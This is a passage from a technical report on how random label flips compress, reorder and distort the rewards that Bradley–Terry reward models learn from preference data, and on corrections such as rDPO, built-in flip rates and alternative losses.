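and suppose annotators compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D. These three links form a tree, so the fitted scores match each link exactly. Without flips, the fit would recover the true rewards.

Now let ε = 0.1 and fix the score of C at 0. A is linked to C by one gap of 4, which label flips compress to g(4) = 2.05. D is linked to C by a gap of 1.9, which becomes g(1.9) = 1.36. B lies another gap of 1.9 above D, so its score is 1.36 + 1.36 = 2.72. B therefore ranks above A by 0.68, and the model predicts that 66% of annotators' labels would favour B in a direct comparison, although 54% would actually favour A.

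This is the population fit, so even unlimited labels on the same three pairs would not correct it. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect the problem either, because the predicted frequencies match the labels exactly, so the KL divergence is zero.

B would still rank first if A's true reward were 10 or 100, because A's score comes from a single comparison with C and can't exceed the ceiling of 2.20. When the true gap between A and B is only 0.2, six flips in a thousand labels are enough to reverse their order. At ε = 0.005 the scores are 3.76 for A and 3.74 for B, and at ε = 0.006 they are 3.715 for A and 3.723 for B.

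For a given true reward, a response's score depends on the length of the steps that link it to C. A response with a true reward of 4 scores 2.05 if one step links it to C, 2.83 with two steps of 2, and 3.10 with four steps of 1. As the steps shrink, the score approaches 3.2, which is 0.8 times the true reward. A response with a true reward of only 2.7, linked to C in three steps of 0.9, scores 2.11 and would rank above a response with a true reward of 4 that annotators had compared only with C.

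Extra comparisons restore the order in this example. The table shows the fitted scores at ε = 0.1 when every listed pair has the same number of comparisons.

| Pairs compared | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True rewards) | 4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| A–C, D–C, B–D | 2.05 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0 |
| A–C, D–C, B–D, A–B | 2.40 | 2.36 | 1.18 | 0 |
| All six pairs | 2.39 | 2.25 | 1.06 | 0 |

Adding the A–B comparison puts A back on top, but by only 0.04. The direct labels favour A weakly, while the indirect comparison through C and D favours B strongly, and the fit averages the two. If annotators compare A with B less than about three quarters as often as each of the other pairs, B ranks first again. With all six pairs, the theorem for balanced comparisons guarantees the correct order.

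Tang and colleagues give an example with five players and four pairings, which also form a tree. Their win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, yet with infinite data the second-best player gets a score of 0.89 and the third-best a score of 4.60. They simulated 10,000 games and resampled them to get intervals of 0.72 to 1.17 for the second-best player and 4.18 to 4.68 for the third-best, so the wrong order looked statistically secure. Tang and colleagues chose their probabilities freely, but the four-response example shows that Bradley–Terry annotators with a small constant error rate are enough to produce the same failure.

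### What this means for sparse preference data

Statistical theory usually doesn't require a balanced comparison graph. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), work on large sets of items typically assumes a graph that is sparse but connected, since a global ranking is impossible without connection. A connected graph can be enough when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the estimated difference between two items using their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between them if every link were a resistor. This resistance is small when many short routes connect the items. A poorly connected pair needs more labels, but the error eventually vanishes. With flipped labels, part of the error remains however many labels annotators supply, and a connected graph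 doesn't guarantee the correct order.

How much this matters in RLHF depends on how developers collect comparisons. If each prompt has just two responses and one label, its comparison graph is a single link, and symmetric flips can't reverse the order of the two responses. Rankings become vulnerable when the reward model carries evidence from one prompt to another through shared features (see the next section). As Halpern and colleagues note, developers sometimes ask annotators to rank a slate of responses and then convert the ranking into pairs. If they use every pair from the slate and each label has the same chance of being wrong, the design is balanced and the noise can't reverse the order within the slate.

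The risk is greatest where responses or models accumulate comparisons against selected opponents. In seven of the eight datasets of games and votes that Tang and colleagues examined, highly rated players tended to meet each other. The correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. Pairing similar items has the advantage that flips distort small gaps almost uniformly. But when a dataset mixes close and lopsided comparisons, an item that reached its position through many close contests gets a higher score than an equally good item that annotators compared with a weak baseline.

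There is evidence that the log-odds from real comparisons don't add up as Bradley–Terry requires, but the cause is unclear. Xing analysed Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, where only 74 of the 496 possible pairs had at least 100 decisive votes. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent accounted for 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model held (p = 0.008). Flips would contribute to this excess, but so would unequal attention, and Xing points out that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can create loops by itself. The loss in predictive accuracy was small, about 0.003 bits per vote before allowing for sampling noise. A small average loss is only weak evidence that the rankings are right, since the four-response reversal involves no loss at all.

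Random errors did less harm in simulations where comparisons covered the items well. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) replaced some outcomes with coin tosses and found that 70% genuine outcomes were enough for a near-optimal ranking. Tossing a coin for 30% of comparisons is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.15. These tests ranked ten items with a budget of 100 comparisons, more than two for each of the 45 possible pairs. Few preference datasets cover the possible pairs this densely, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of comparisons.

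Estimating each pair's win probability separately avoids the assumption of a single score, but it predicts less accurately when data are sparse. Tang and colleagues measured an average prediction loss of 0.604 for Elo and 0.669 for separate pair frequencies on matches of Renju, a board game. Even in Chatbot Arena, with about 23,000 votes per model, Elo was slightly better (0.661 against 0.662). Separate frequencies also give no prediction for pairs that nobody has compared, and predicting those is the main purpose of a reward model.

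Building the flip rate into the predicted probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes the conflict. In the four-response example, fitting the three links with an assumed rate of exactly 0.1 recovers the true rewards of 4 for A and 3.8 for B. But the assumed rate has to be accurate, because A's score depends on a pair whose labels are already near the ceiling. With an assumed rate of 0.09, A scores 3.48 and B scores 3.65, so the order is still wrong. Comparing the leading candidates directly is a safer check, since symmetric flips can weaken the majority preference between them but never reverse it.

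## Reward models built on features: a smaller scale and shifted trade-offs

A reward model computes its scores from features of the responses, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as correctness and clarity. Write x for the list of feature differences between the two responses in a comparison and w for the true weights. The reward gap is then

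Δ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is now a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences, without an intercept. The last layer of a neural reward model is usually a linear model of this kind, applied to features the rest of the network has learned.

Write y = +1 for a label that favours a and y = −1 for one that favours b. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives one equation per feature for the fitted weights v:

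average of yx = average of tanh(v·x/2) x.

The left side is the average feature difference between the chosen and the rejected response. Symmetric flips multiply it by exactly 1 − 2ε for every feature, because they multiply every lead by that factor. If the right side were proportional to v, the flips would only multiply every weight by 1 − 2ε. But tanh levels off, so the change in the weights depends on how large the gaps are and which features produce them.

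### When flips change only the scale

Logistic regression can recover the proportions between the weights even when the true choice probabilities don't follow the logistic curve. Ruud gave conditions for this in 1983, and *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) proved a similar result for a broad class of regression methods with convex losses. But Ruud assumed that some multiple of the true weights solves the fitting equations, and neither result ruled out a multiple of zero or below, which would erase or reverse every effect. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2026) settled both points by proving that, with unlimited data, the fitted weights equal the true weights w multiplied by a single positive number c.

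Their theorem has two main conditions. The first is that label errors may depend on the features only through the reward gap. Symmetric flips satisfy this, because a label favours response a with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), whichever features produce the gap Δ. A flip rate that rises with response length would violate it.

The second condition is that, among all comparisons in the dataset with the same gap, the average difference in each feature must be a linear function of that gap. If the two responses are ordered at random, the average difference must be proportional to the gap. For example, if pairs with a gap of 1 differ by 0.2 units of correctness on average, pairs with a gap of 4 must differ by 0.8 units on average. The condition holds when the feature differences follow a multivariate normal distribution or another distribution with elliptical contours.

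To see why the conditions are enough, try v = cw in the fitting equations. At each gap, replace x by its average, which is some fixed vector times Δ. That vector appears on both sides, so the equations for all features reduce to a single one:

(1 − 2ε) × average of Δ tanh(Δ/2) = average of Δ tanh(cΔ/2).

One number c is enough to solve it.

Chang and colleagues call the second condition restrictive. Weighting the comparisons so that their features look normally distributed can make it hold approximately, but this requires estimating the features' joint density, which is hard with more than a handful of features. The proof also assumes that at least one feature varies continuously over the entire real line. It allows an intercept, which the Bradley–Terry model lacks, but the best intercept is zero when the order of the two responses is random.

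When the conditions hold, the damage is mild, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy earns the highest reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy (Kallus, 2025, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*). A developer who sets a KL coefficient instead of a divergence limit would have to adjust the coefficient to get the same policy.

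### Why the scale falls below 1 − 2ε

The single equation also shows that c lies strictly between 0 and 1 − 2ε. The right side rises with c. It is zero at c = 0, which is too small, and it is too large at c = 1 − 2ε, because tanh flattens as its argument grows, so tanh((1 − 2ε)Δ/2) exceeds (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2) for every positive gap. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation* (Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson, 2021) uses a similar argument to prove that mislabelling makes one-feature logistic regression underestimate the slope. This result holds even if the error rate varies, as long as errors reduce the average feature difference between the two classes.

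How far c falls below 1 − 2ε depends on the spread of the gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero and ε = 0.1, solving the equation numerically gives a c of about 0.74 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.64 for a standard deviation of 2. c approaches 1 − 2ε = 0.8 only when nearly all gaps are small.

An example with one feature shows the effect of large gaps. Let the true weight be 1, and let half the comparisons have a feature difference of 1 and half a difference of 4, so that the gaps are also 1 and 4. With ε = 0.1, 68.5% and 88.6% of the labels favour the better response. The fitted weight c satisfies

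1 × (σ(c) − 0.685) + 4 × (σ(4c) − 0.886) = 0,

and the solution is c ≈ 0.545.

Fitted separately, the narrow pairs would give a weight of 0.776 and the wide pairs 0.512, as the compression table implies. The joint estimate is much closer to 0.512 because wide pairs have more influence on c. The equation multiplies each prediction error by the pair's feature difference x, and a change in c also moves the prediction for a wide pair more. A pair's influence is roughly proportional to x²σ′(cx), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. This is about 0.23 for a narrow pair and 1.46 for a wide one, so a wide pair counts about six times as much.

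The model predicts that 63.3% of labels for the narrow pairs favour the better response, which is five percentage points too low, while its prediction for the wide pairs is only about one point too high. The scale falls from 0.776 to 0.673 even when only one comparison in ten has a gap of 4 and the rest have a gap of 1.

More labels don't remove this bias either. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports simulations of multiclass logistic regression in which the error of an ordinary fit to noisy labels did not fall as the sample grew.

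### One lapse in 300 trials

*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) describes a case of the same leverage in research on human perception. An observer tries to detect a faint visual stimulus, choosing between two alternatives on each trial. There are six blocks of 50 trials, each block at a different intensity. After 299 trials the observer has made no mistakes at the highest intensity, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong. Performance at that intensity drops from 100% to 98%, and the fitted slope drops to 0.560.

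The cause is the logarithm in the likelihood. Before the lapse, the fitted curve implied a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ for an error at the highest intensity. The negative logarithm of that probability is 33, so a single error there would add 33 to the loss. Because the curve has to reach 100% eventually, the fit can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve. The flatter curve gives the error a probability of about 0.2% and cuts its loss to about 6, but fits worse elsewhere. When Wichmann and Hill included a lapse rate in the fit, they estimated it at 1.4%, and the slope stayed at 1.062.

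They concede that the example might look exaggerated, because the last intensity lies far above the others. Their curve, a Weibull function, also approaches 100% much faster than a logistic curve. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, later replicated the bias from ignoring lapses, but not their claim that estimating the lapse rate essentially removes it.

The effect under the logistic loss is weaker but has the same direction. For a pair with feature difference x and predicted gap Δ, a label that agrees with the prediction pushes the weight up by x(1 − σ(Δ)), and a label that contradicts it pushes the weight down by xσ(Δ), which is e^Δ times as large. At a gap of 4, one contrary label offsets about 55 agreeing ones, and at a gap of 8 it offsets almost 3,000. Soft choice produces contrary labels in exactly the proportion needed for the two pushes to balance at the true weight. Flips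 add extra contrary labels, and the relative increase is greatest at large gaps, where genuine ones are rare.

### When the trade-off between features changes

If the second condition fails, flips can change the proportions between the weights. Suppose one unit of correctness is worth 4 and one unit of clarity is worth 1. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair differ by one unit in either correctness or clarity, but not both. The gap is 4 in pairs that differ in correctness and 1 in pairs that differ in clarity. The average difference in correctness is one unit at a gap of 4 and zero at a gap of 1, so it is not proportional to the gap.

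Each weight now depends on its own kind of pair. Label noise of ε = 0.1 shrinks the weight on correctness from 4 to 2.05 and the weight on clarity from 1 to 0.78. A unit of correctness was worth four units of clarity and is now worth about 2.6.

Take a new response that is one unit more correct than another but three units less clear. The true gap is 4 − 3 = +1, so 73% of annotators would prefer it. The fitted gap is

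2.05 − 3 × 0.776 ≈ −0.28,

and the model predicts that only 43% would. The flip rate was the same for every comparison, and both fitted weights have the right sign.

This reversal can occur even if every prompt has only two responses, unlike the reversals from sparse comparisons. The majority label for every compared pair is still correct after the flips, but the model misranks two responses to a new prompt.

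How much a feature's weight shrinks depends on the size of the gaps in the pairs where it appears, not on its importance. If annotators had judged clarity in pairs four units apart, those pairs would also have had a gap of 4. Both weights would then have shrunk by the same factor, to 2.05 and 0.51, and the new response would still have led, by 0.51. A feature loses relative weight when it appears mainly in lopsided comparisons, as a serious factual error might if annotators mostly see it next to a correct answer of similar style.

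Even a few comparisons that trade one feature against the other can change the fit substantially. Suppose annotators also compare pairs like the new one, in which one response has one more unit of correctness but three fewer units of clarity. If these pairs are as common as each of the other two kinds, their fitted gap becomes +0.69, close to the 0.78 that their own labels imply. About three of them for every hundred of each other kind are enough to make the fitted gap positive. These pairs have a large influence because their labels directly contradict the fitted trade-off.

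### The Long–Servedio theorem

A well-known theorem from classification shows how severe the change of direction can be. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Many boosting methods choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, that falls towards zero as an example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary.

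The theorem shows that, for every such loss and every flip rate above zero and below one half, there is a set of four examples with two features that a weighted sum can classify perfectly, but the weights that minimise the expected loss under flips get two of the four wrong. That is no more accurate than tossing a coin. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, restate the theorem for linear methods, including logistic regression, and point out that the construction works only without an intercept. The Bradley–Terry model has no intercept, so the example also applies to comparisons.

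The correct label for all four examples is that a is better than b. Their feature differences are (1, 0) for the "large margin" example, (γ, 5γ) for the "puller" and (γ, −γ) for each of the two identical "penalizers", where γ is a small positive number. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right.

Long and Servedio's labels are deterministic apart from the noise, and Bradley–Terry annotators' choices are almost deterministic too when the true reward gaps are large. The table shows an example with γ = 0.02, ε = 0.1 and true weights of 500 and 0, where the fitted weights are about 2.45 and 9.27.

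| Comparison | Feature differences | True gap | Labels favouring a | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 500 | 90% | 2.45 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 10 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 10 | 90% | −0.14 |

The first feature alone would need a weight of 110 to match the labels of the three small comparisons, giving each a predicted gap of 2.20. But that weight would give the large-margin comparison a predicted gap of 110, and the one label in ten that contradicts it would each add about 110 to the loss. The weight therefore stays near 2.45 and contributes only 0.05 to the gap in each small comparison. The fit compensates by putting a positive weight on the worthless second feature, which improves the fit to the puller and worsens the fit to the two penalizers. The puller's difference in that feature is five times as large, so it outweighs both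 penalizers, and the model gets them wrong even though 90% of their labels are right.

Long and Servedio also ran simulations with features that were always +1 or −1. Each of the 100 datasets had 4,000 examples and 21 features, and a majority vote of the features gave the correct class for every example. After they flipped 10% of the labels, LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, had an average training error of 30%, and two other boosting methods had 27% and 33%. So the failure doesn't require features as finely tuned as those in the proof, though these datasets were also built from large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers.

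The theorem is a worst-case result. Its examples are constructed for a given loss and flip rate, so it doesn't imply that typical datasets behave this way. For the logistic loss at ε = 0.1, the fit gets the two penalizers wrong only if γ is below about 0.057, which makes the largest true gap more than 17 times the smallest. With a larger γ, the fit classifies all four examples correctly despite the flips. Long and Servedio leave open whether such methods can tolerate flip rates that are low enough relative to γ.

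Many later papers blamed the convex loss for this failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the restriction to weighted sums is responsible. They designed a boosting algorithm that can also build other models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails with weighted sums, but with the other models it learns the best possible predictor at any flip rate below one half. This agrees with the result for single pairs, since a model that can give each of the three distinct comparisons its own gap will fit their compressed gaps, which always have the right sign. But richer models need more data, as van Rooyen and colleagues note.

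### Reducing the influence of large gaps

For models that remain linear, one option is a different loss. If a method minimises the squared error between v·x and the label y, its weights are a fixed matrix times the average of yx. Flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ε, so they rescale the weights and never change their direction, whatever the features. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong penalty on the squared size of the weights gives the logistic loss nearly the same protection, because it keeps predicted gaps close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. (A limit on the sum of the absolute weights, fixed in advance, does not protect, according to Long and Servedio.)

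They also propose a linear loss, 1 − y(v·x), which they call unhinged. In their test on Long and Servedio's example, it made no errors at flip rates up to 40%. The hinge loss, which replaces negative values of the same expression with zero, averaged 15% error at a flip rate of 10% and 42% at a flip rate of 40%.

A method can be robust to flips and still be inaccurate. In the example with correctness and clarity, squared error gives weights of 0.96 and 0.46 even without flips, because it fits the difference between the two responses' win probabilities, which levels off at 1. The new response then scores 0.42 below its rival, although it is better. Flips at a rate of 0.1 multiply both weights by 0.8, so the ranking is still wrong. The unhinged loss and the strong penalty give the same ratio between the weights. These methods keep flips from changing a classifier's direction, but a reward model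 also needs the right trade-off between features, which they can estimate less accurately than the ordinary fit does.

Building the flip rate into the predicted probabilities avoids this problem. With the correct rate, the population fit recovers the true weights of 4 and 1. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, trace the approach to Copas in 1988 and show how it changes the fitting equations. Ordinary logistic regression gives every observation a weight of 1. With a built-in flip rate, the weight becomes

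(1 − 2ε) / [(1 − ε + εe^(−Δ))(1 − ε + εe^Δ)],

where Δ is the predicted gap. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.14 for a gap of 4 and 0.003 for a gap of 8. The correction thus removes most of the leverage of large gaps.

Hung and colleagues object that this formula also reduces the weight of correct labels when the gap is large, and that the fit is sensitive to a wrong model of the errors. Their alternative reduces an observation's weight only when its label contradicts the prediction, and a tuning parameter controls the size of the reduction. As that parameter grows, the bias vanishes but the estimates become less precise. The bias vanishes even if the flip rate varies across observations, provided that flips in both directions are equally likely for each observation.

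Kallus assumes no particular curve between reward gaps and choice probabilities. One of the proposed methods fits a policy together with the rising curve that best matches the labels. Flips at a constant rate leave the curve rising, so the method doesn't require the flip rate. In the example with correctness and clarity, the original two kinds of pairs are enough to show only that one unit of correctness is worth more than one unit of clarity, because any weights in that order fit the labels under some rising curve. To estimate how much more it is worth, the method also needs comparisons between responses that differ in both features at once.

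## How many labels flips cost, and what happens in trained networks

A fit that uses the correct flip rate recovers the true reward gap given unlimited labels. With limited labels, its estimate is less precise than it would be without flips, because each label carries less information about the gap. This loss of information is moderate for close pairs and very large for lopsided ones. Neural networks are usually trained on one label per pair and can memorise it, so they may never reach the fit that unlimited labels would give.

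### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation determines an unknown quantity. If each label carries information I about the gap Δ, an estimate from n labels has a standard error of about 1/√(nI) when n is large. For a label that favours response a with probability p̃, I is the squared derivative of p̃ with respect to Δ, divided by the label's variance, p̃(1 − p̃).

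Let p = σ(Δ) be the probability before flips. Its slope is p(1 − p), and p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε. Hence

I = [(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)]² / (p̃(1 − p̃)).

Without flips, this reduces to p(1 − p). Multiplying out the denominator gives

p̃(1 − p̃) = (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε),

so for the same precision, flips multiply the number of labels by

1 + ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p)].

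The table applies this at ε = 0.1. The last two columns give the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.1.

| True gap Δ | Multiplier | Labels without flips | Labels with flips at a known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 400 | 625 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 509 | 872 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 952 | 2,230 |
| 4 | 8.96 | 5,660 | 50,700 |
| 8 | 420 | 298,000 | 125 million |

At a gap of zero, the multiplier is exactly (1 − 2ε)^−2, which is 1.23 for a flip rate of 5%, 2.8 for 20%, 6.25 for 30% and 25 for 40%. For large gaps, the multiplier grows in proportion to e^Δ, because the only evidence of a large gap's size is how rarely annotators choose the worse response. At a gap of 4, they choose it 1.8% of the time, and these choices must be distinguished from a much larger number of flips. Even a 1% flip rate multiplies the number of labels needed for a gap of 8 by 32.

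An ordinary fit doesn't show this loss, because it estimates the compressed gap with a precision that depends only on p̃(1 − p̃). At a true gap of 4, it needs fewer than 1,000 labels to reach a standard error of 0.1, compared with 5,660 without flips. The estimate looks more precise, but it converges to 2.05 instead of 4.

Finding out which of two responses is better takes far fewer labels than measuring the reward gap between them. At a gap of 4, the majority of three labels is right more than 99% of the time without flips. When labels flip with probability ε = 0.1, seven labels are enough to pass 99%. Flips can therefore leave a model's rankings almost unchanged while making the sizes of its gaps very hard to recover.

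### An error bound for models with features

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for their corrected loss, which they call robust DPO (rDPO). With d parameters and n comparisons, the error in the fitted parameters is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(d/n).

Matching the accuracy of clean labels then takes about (1 − 2ε)^−2 times as many comparisons, the same factor as for a pair with a gap of zero.

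The bound assumes a known flip rate, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and bounded features and parameters. It also assumes a log-linear policy, which amounts to training only the last layer of a language model. The feature differences in the data must vary in every direction, or some parameters stay undetermined. For a full neural network, the bound contains an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. Turning the bound into a guarantee about the policy's reward also requires the starting model's responses to cover the whole feature space.

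The bound understates how many more labels flips require on lopsided pairs, which is why it seems to conflict with the multiplier of 9 at a gap of 4. It also divides by s, the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps. For a single pair, a bound of this form replaces p̃(1 − p̃) with its maximum of one quarter, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 100/(4(1 − 2ε)²s²) labels. At a gap of 4, that is about 80,000 labels without flips and 125,000 with them. Both figures are enough labels, but the first is 14 times too high and the second only 2.5 times, so their ratio is well below 9.

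The choice of correction matters too. Return to the one-feature example in which half the comparisons have a gap of 1, half have a gap of 4 and the true weight is 1. Without flips, one comparison carries information about the weight equal to the average of x²p(1 − p), which is 0.240. With the flip rate of 0.1 built into the predicted probabilities, the average of x²I is 0.073, so the fit needs 3.3 times as many comparisons. For the corrected loss, the variance of the estimate times n is

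[average of x²p̃(1 − p̃) / (1 − 2ε)²] / [average of x²p(1 − p)]² = 1.435 / 0.240² ≈ 25.0,

and 25.0 × 0.240 ≈ 6.0 times as many comparisons. Both methods approach the true weight. The built-in rate is more efficient because it gives little influence to the wide pairs, whose labels say little about the size of the gap after flips.

### Flips added for privacy

Labels are sometimes flipped deliberately to protect annotators' privacy, because a preference can reveal something personal. Label differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer from it. In the local version, each label passes through a random procedure before the developer sees it. The procedure has privacy parameter κ if changing the true label changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^κ. A smaller κ means more privacy.

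The standard procedure is randomised response, which keeps a label with probability e^κ/(1 + e^κ) and reverses it otherwise. The flip rate ε is then 1/(1 + e^κ), so the ceiling log((1 − ε)/ε) equals κ. A flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to κ = 2.20. Stronger privacy at κ = 1 requires flipping 27% of labels, which multiplies the number of labels needed for a close pair by 4.7 and caps the compressed gap at 1.

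Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study this setting for reward models with linear features. Two of the three also worked on rDPO, and the corrected loss is the same. Its error bound contains the factor (e^κ + 1)/(e^κ − 1), which equals 1/(1 − 2ε). They also prove that no estimator with local label privacy can do much better. Its expected squared error is at least of order

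d/n + d/((e^κ − 1)²n),

which matches the upper bound except for a factor that depends on how large the gaps can be. The loss of information is thus a cost of local privacy, whatever the fitting method. It is smaller if annotators trust a central party with their true labels. That party can add noise once, to the training objective, and the extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

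Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for the fit with a built-in flip rate only when the ceiling κ exceeds the largest true gap that their assumptions allow. This restriction comes from their proof, which needs a strongly convex loss, and it does not make the estimate worse. In the one-feature example, the largest gap is 4 and the ceiling is 2.20, yet the fit with the built-in rate needs fewer comparisons than the corrected loss.

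The developer knows the flip rate exactly only when labels are flipped deliberately to protect privacy, because the rate of accidental annotator errors isn't recorded.

### From unlimited data to one label per pair

All these calculations assume that labels accumulate faster than the model can fit them individually. That assumption does not hold for a large network trained on pairs with one label each. If the network can rank every training pair as labelled, including the flipped ones, no finite set of rewards minimises the loss, just as for a single pair whose labels all agree.

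In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide reward gaps into grades. If the model places every training example in the right grade, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always reduces the loss. They therefore penalize large thresholds.

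The rDPO loss makes the problem worse. For a predicted gap d in the labelled direction, it subtracts a multiple of the opposite label's loss, which is about d when d is large. The corrected loss on that pair therefore falls without limit as d grows, roughly as −εd/(1 − 2ε). Chowdhury and colleagues' gradient formula points to the same behaviour, because the size of the ordinary loss's gradient shrinks to zero as the gap grows, while the corrected loss adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. The correction is right on average over many labels, but a network that memorises individual labels fits each one separately.

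The effect of the flips then depends on training time, measured here as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If one gap has a true value of 4, and its estimate d starts at zero and follows the average gradient, then d changes at the rate p̃ − σ(d).

| Training time | Estimate without flips | Estimate at ε = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 1.89 | 0.70 |
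| 100 | 3.80 | 2.05 | 0.54 |
| unlimited | 4.00 | 2.05 | 0.51 |

Near d = 0 the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so each label pushes the estimate up or down by nearly the same amount. Flips therefore multiply the speed of learning by 1 − 2ε, whatever the true gap. Because the ceiling on the estimated gap only matters later in training, a short run can shrink gaps almost uniformly, even for pairs that a long run would compress unevenly.

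This calculation leaves out memorisation. In a single pass through the data, every label is new when the network learns from it, so each step follows the population gradient on average. From the second pass onwards, the network can start to fit individual label errors. Regularisation, a small learning rate and early stopping all delay this.

### What theory guarantees for short training

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse training that stops after a finite number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and related losses. They model prompts as points on a sphere, in two clusters around different directions. Each cluster has a different correct response, and noise flips each training label with probability ε.

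Suppose there are N training examples in d dimensions, and a number γ measures how tightly the clusters concentrate. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N / N). With 4,096 dimensions, as in the Llama model they test, and γ = 0.5, the exponent is about −82. Well-separated data can therefore tolerate almost any flip rate below one half, given enough examples. The required number grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which contains the same factor as the information in a close pair. Near a flip rate of one half, the error rate rises almost in a straight line towards 50%.

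Im and Li prove nearly the same bound for labels drawn at a higher temperature, after converting the temperature to a flip rate. The theorem covers only ranking errors, not the size of the learned gaps, and it applies to training so short that the ceiling would hardly have an effect.

Their experiments follow the predicted pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on two Anthropic datasets of statements expressing a particular behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5 and ten runs each. Accuracy began its roughly linear decline at a higher flip rate on the dataset with better-separated statements ("willingness to make acausal trades") than on the other ("desire to remove safety precautions").

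### Experiments with long and short training

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An image's true reward is the digit it shows. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, flipped a fraction of them and trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs. The third column, calculated for this report, gives the accuracy that the model trained on unflipped labels would have if a share of its predictions equal to the flip rate were reversed.

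| Flip rate | Logistic loss | Clean model, predictions reversed at the flip rate | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 81.8% | 89.9% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 73.9% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 58.0% | 70.8% |

The second and third columns agree to within one percentage point, so the network's predictions were about as unreliable as individual training labels, which is what memorisation would produce. At a flip rate of 0.1, 10,000 labels are plenty to put ten digits in order, so lack of information is not the cause. The ramp loss, which limits how much any one label can contribute, did much better, but it loses the size of the gaps between rewards. Nishimori and colleagues prove that losses of this kind preserve the order of the rewards, and note that they do not recover the rewards themselves.

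Flipped labels did less damage in language models trained for less time. In the same paper, Llama-3.2-3B trained on 20,000 comparisons by DPO for one epoch. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a judge model preferred its responses to reference responses 84.5% of the time without added flips and 79.6% at a flip rate of 0.4. On UltraFeedback, the figure fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. These results don't isolate the effect of training time, because the task, the model and the measure all differ from the digit test. The model had also trained on the preferred responses before DPO.

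It is unclear how much the rDPO correction helps in practice. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, and its win rates stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues found a clear benefit when they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with a flip rate of 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO and 0.88 with DPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model first and then a policy, the average reward was 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.78 with the ordinary one.

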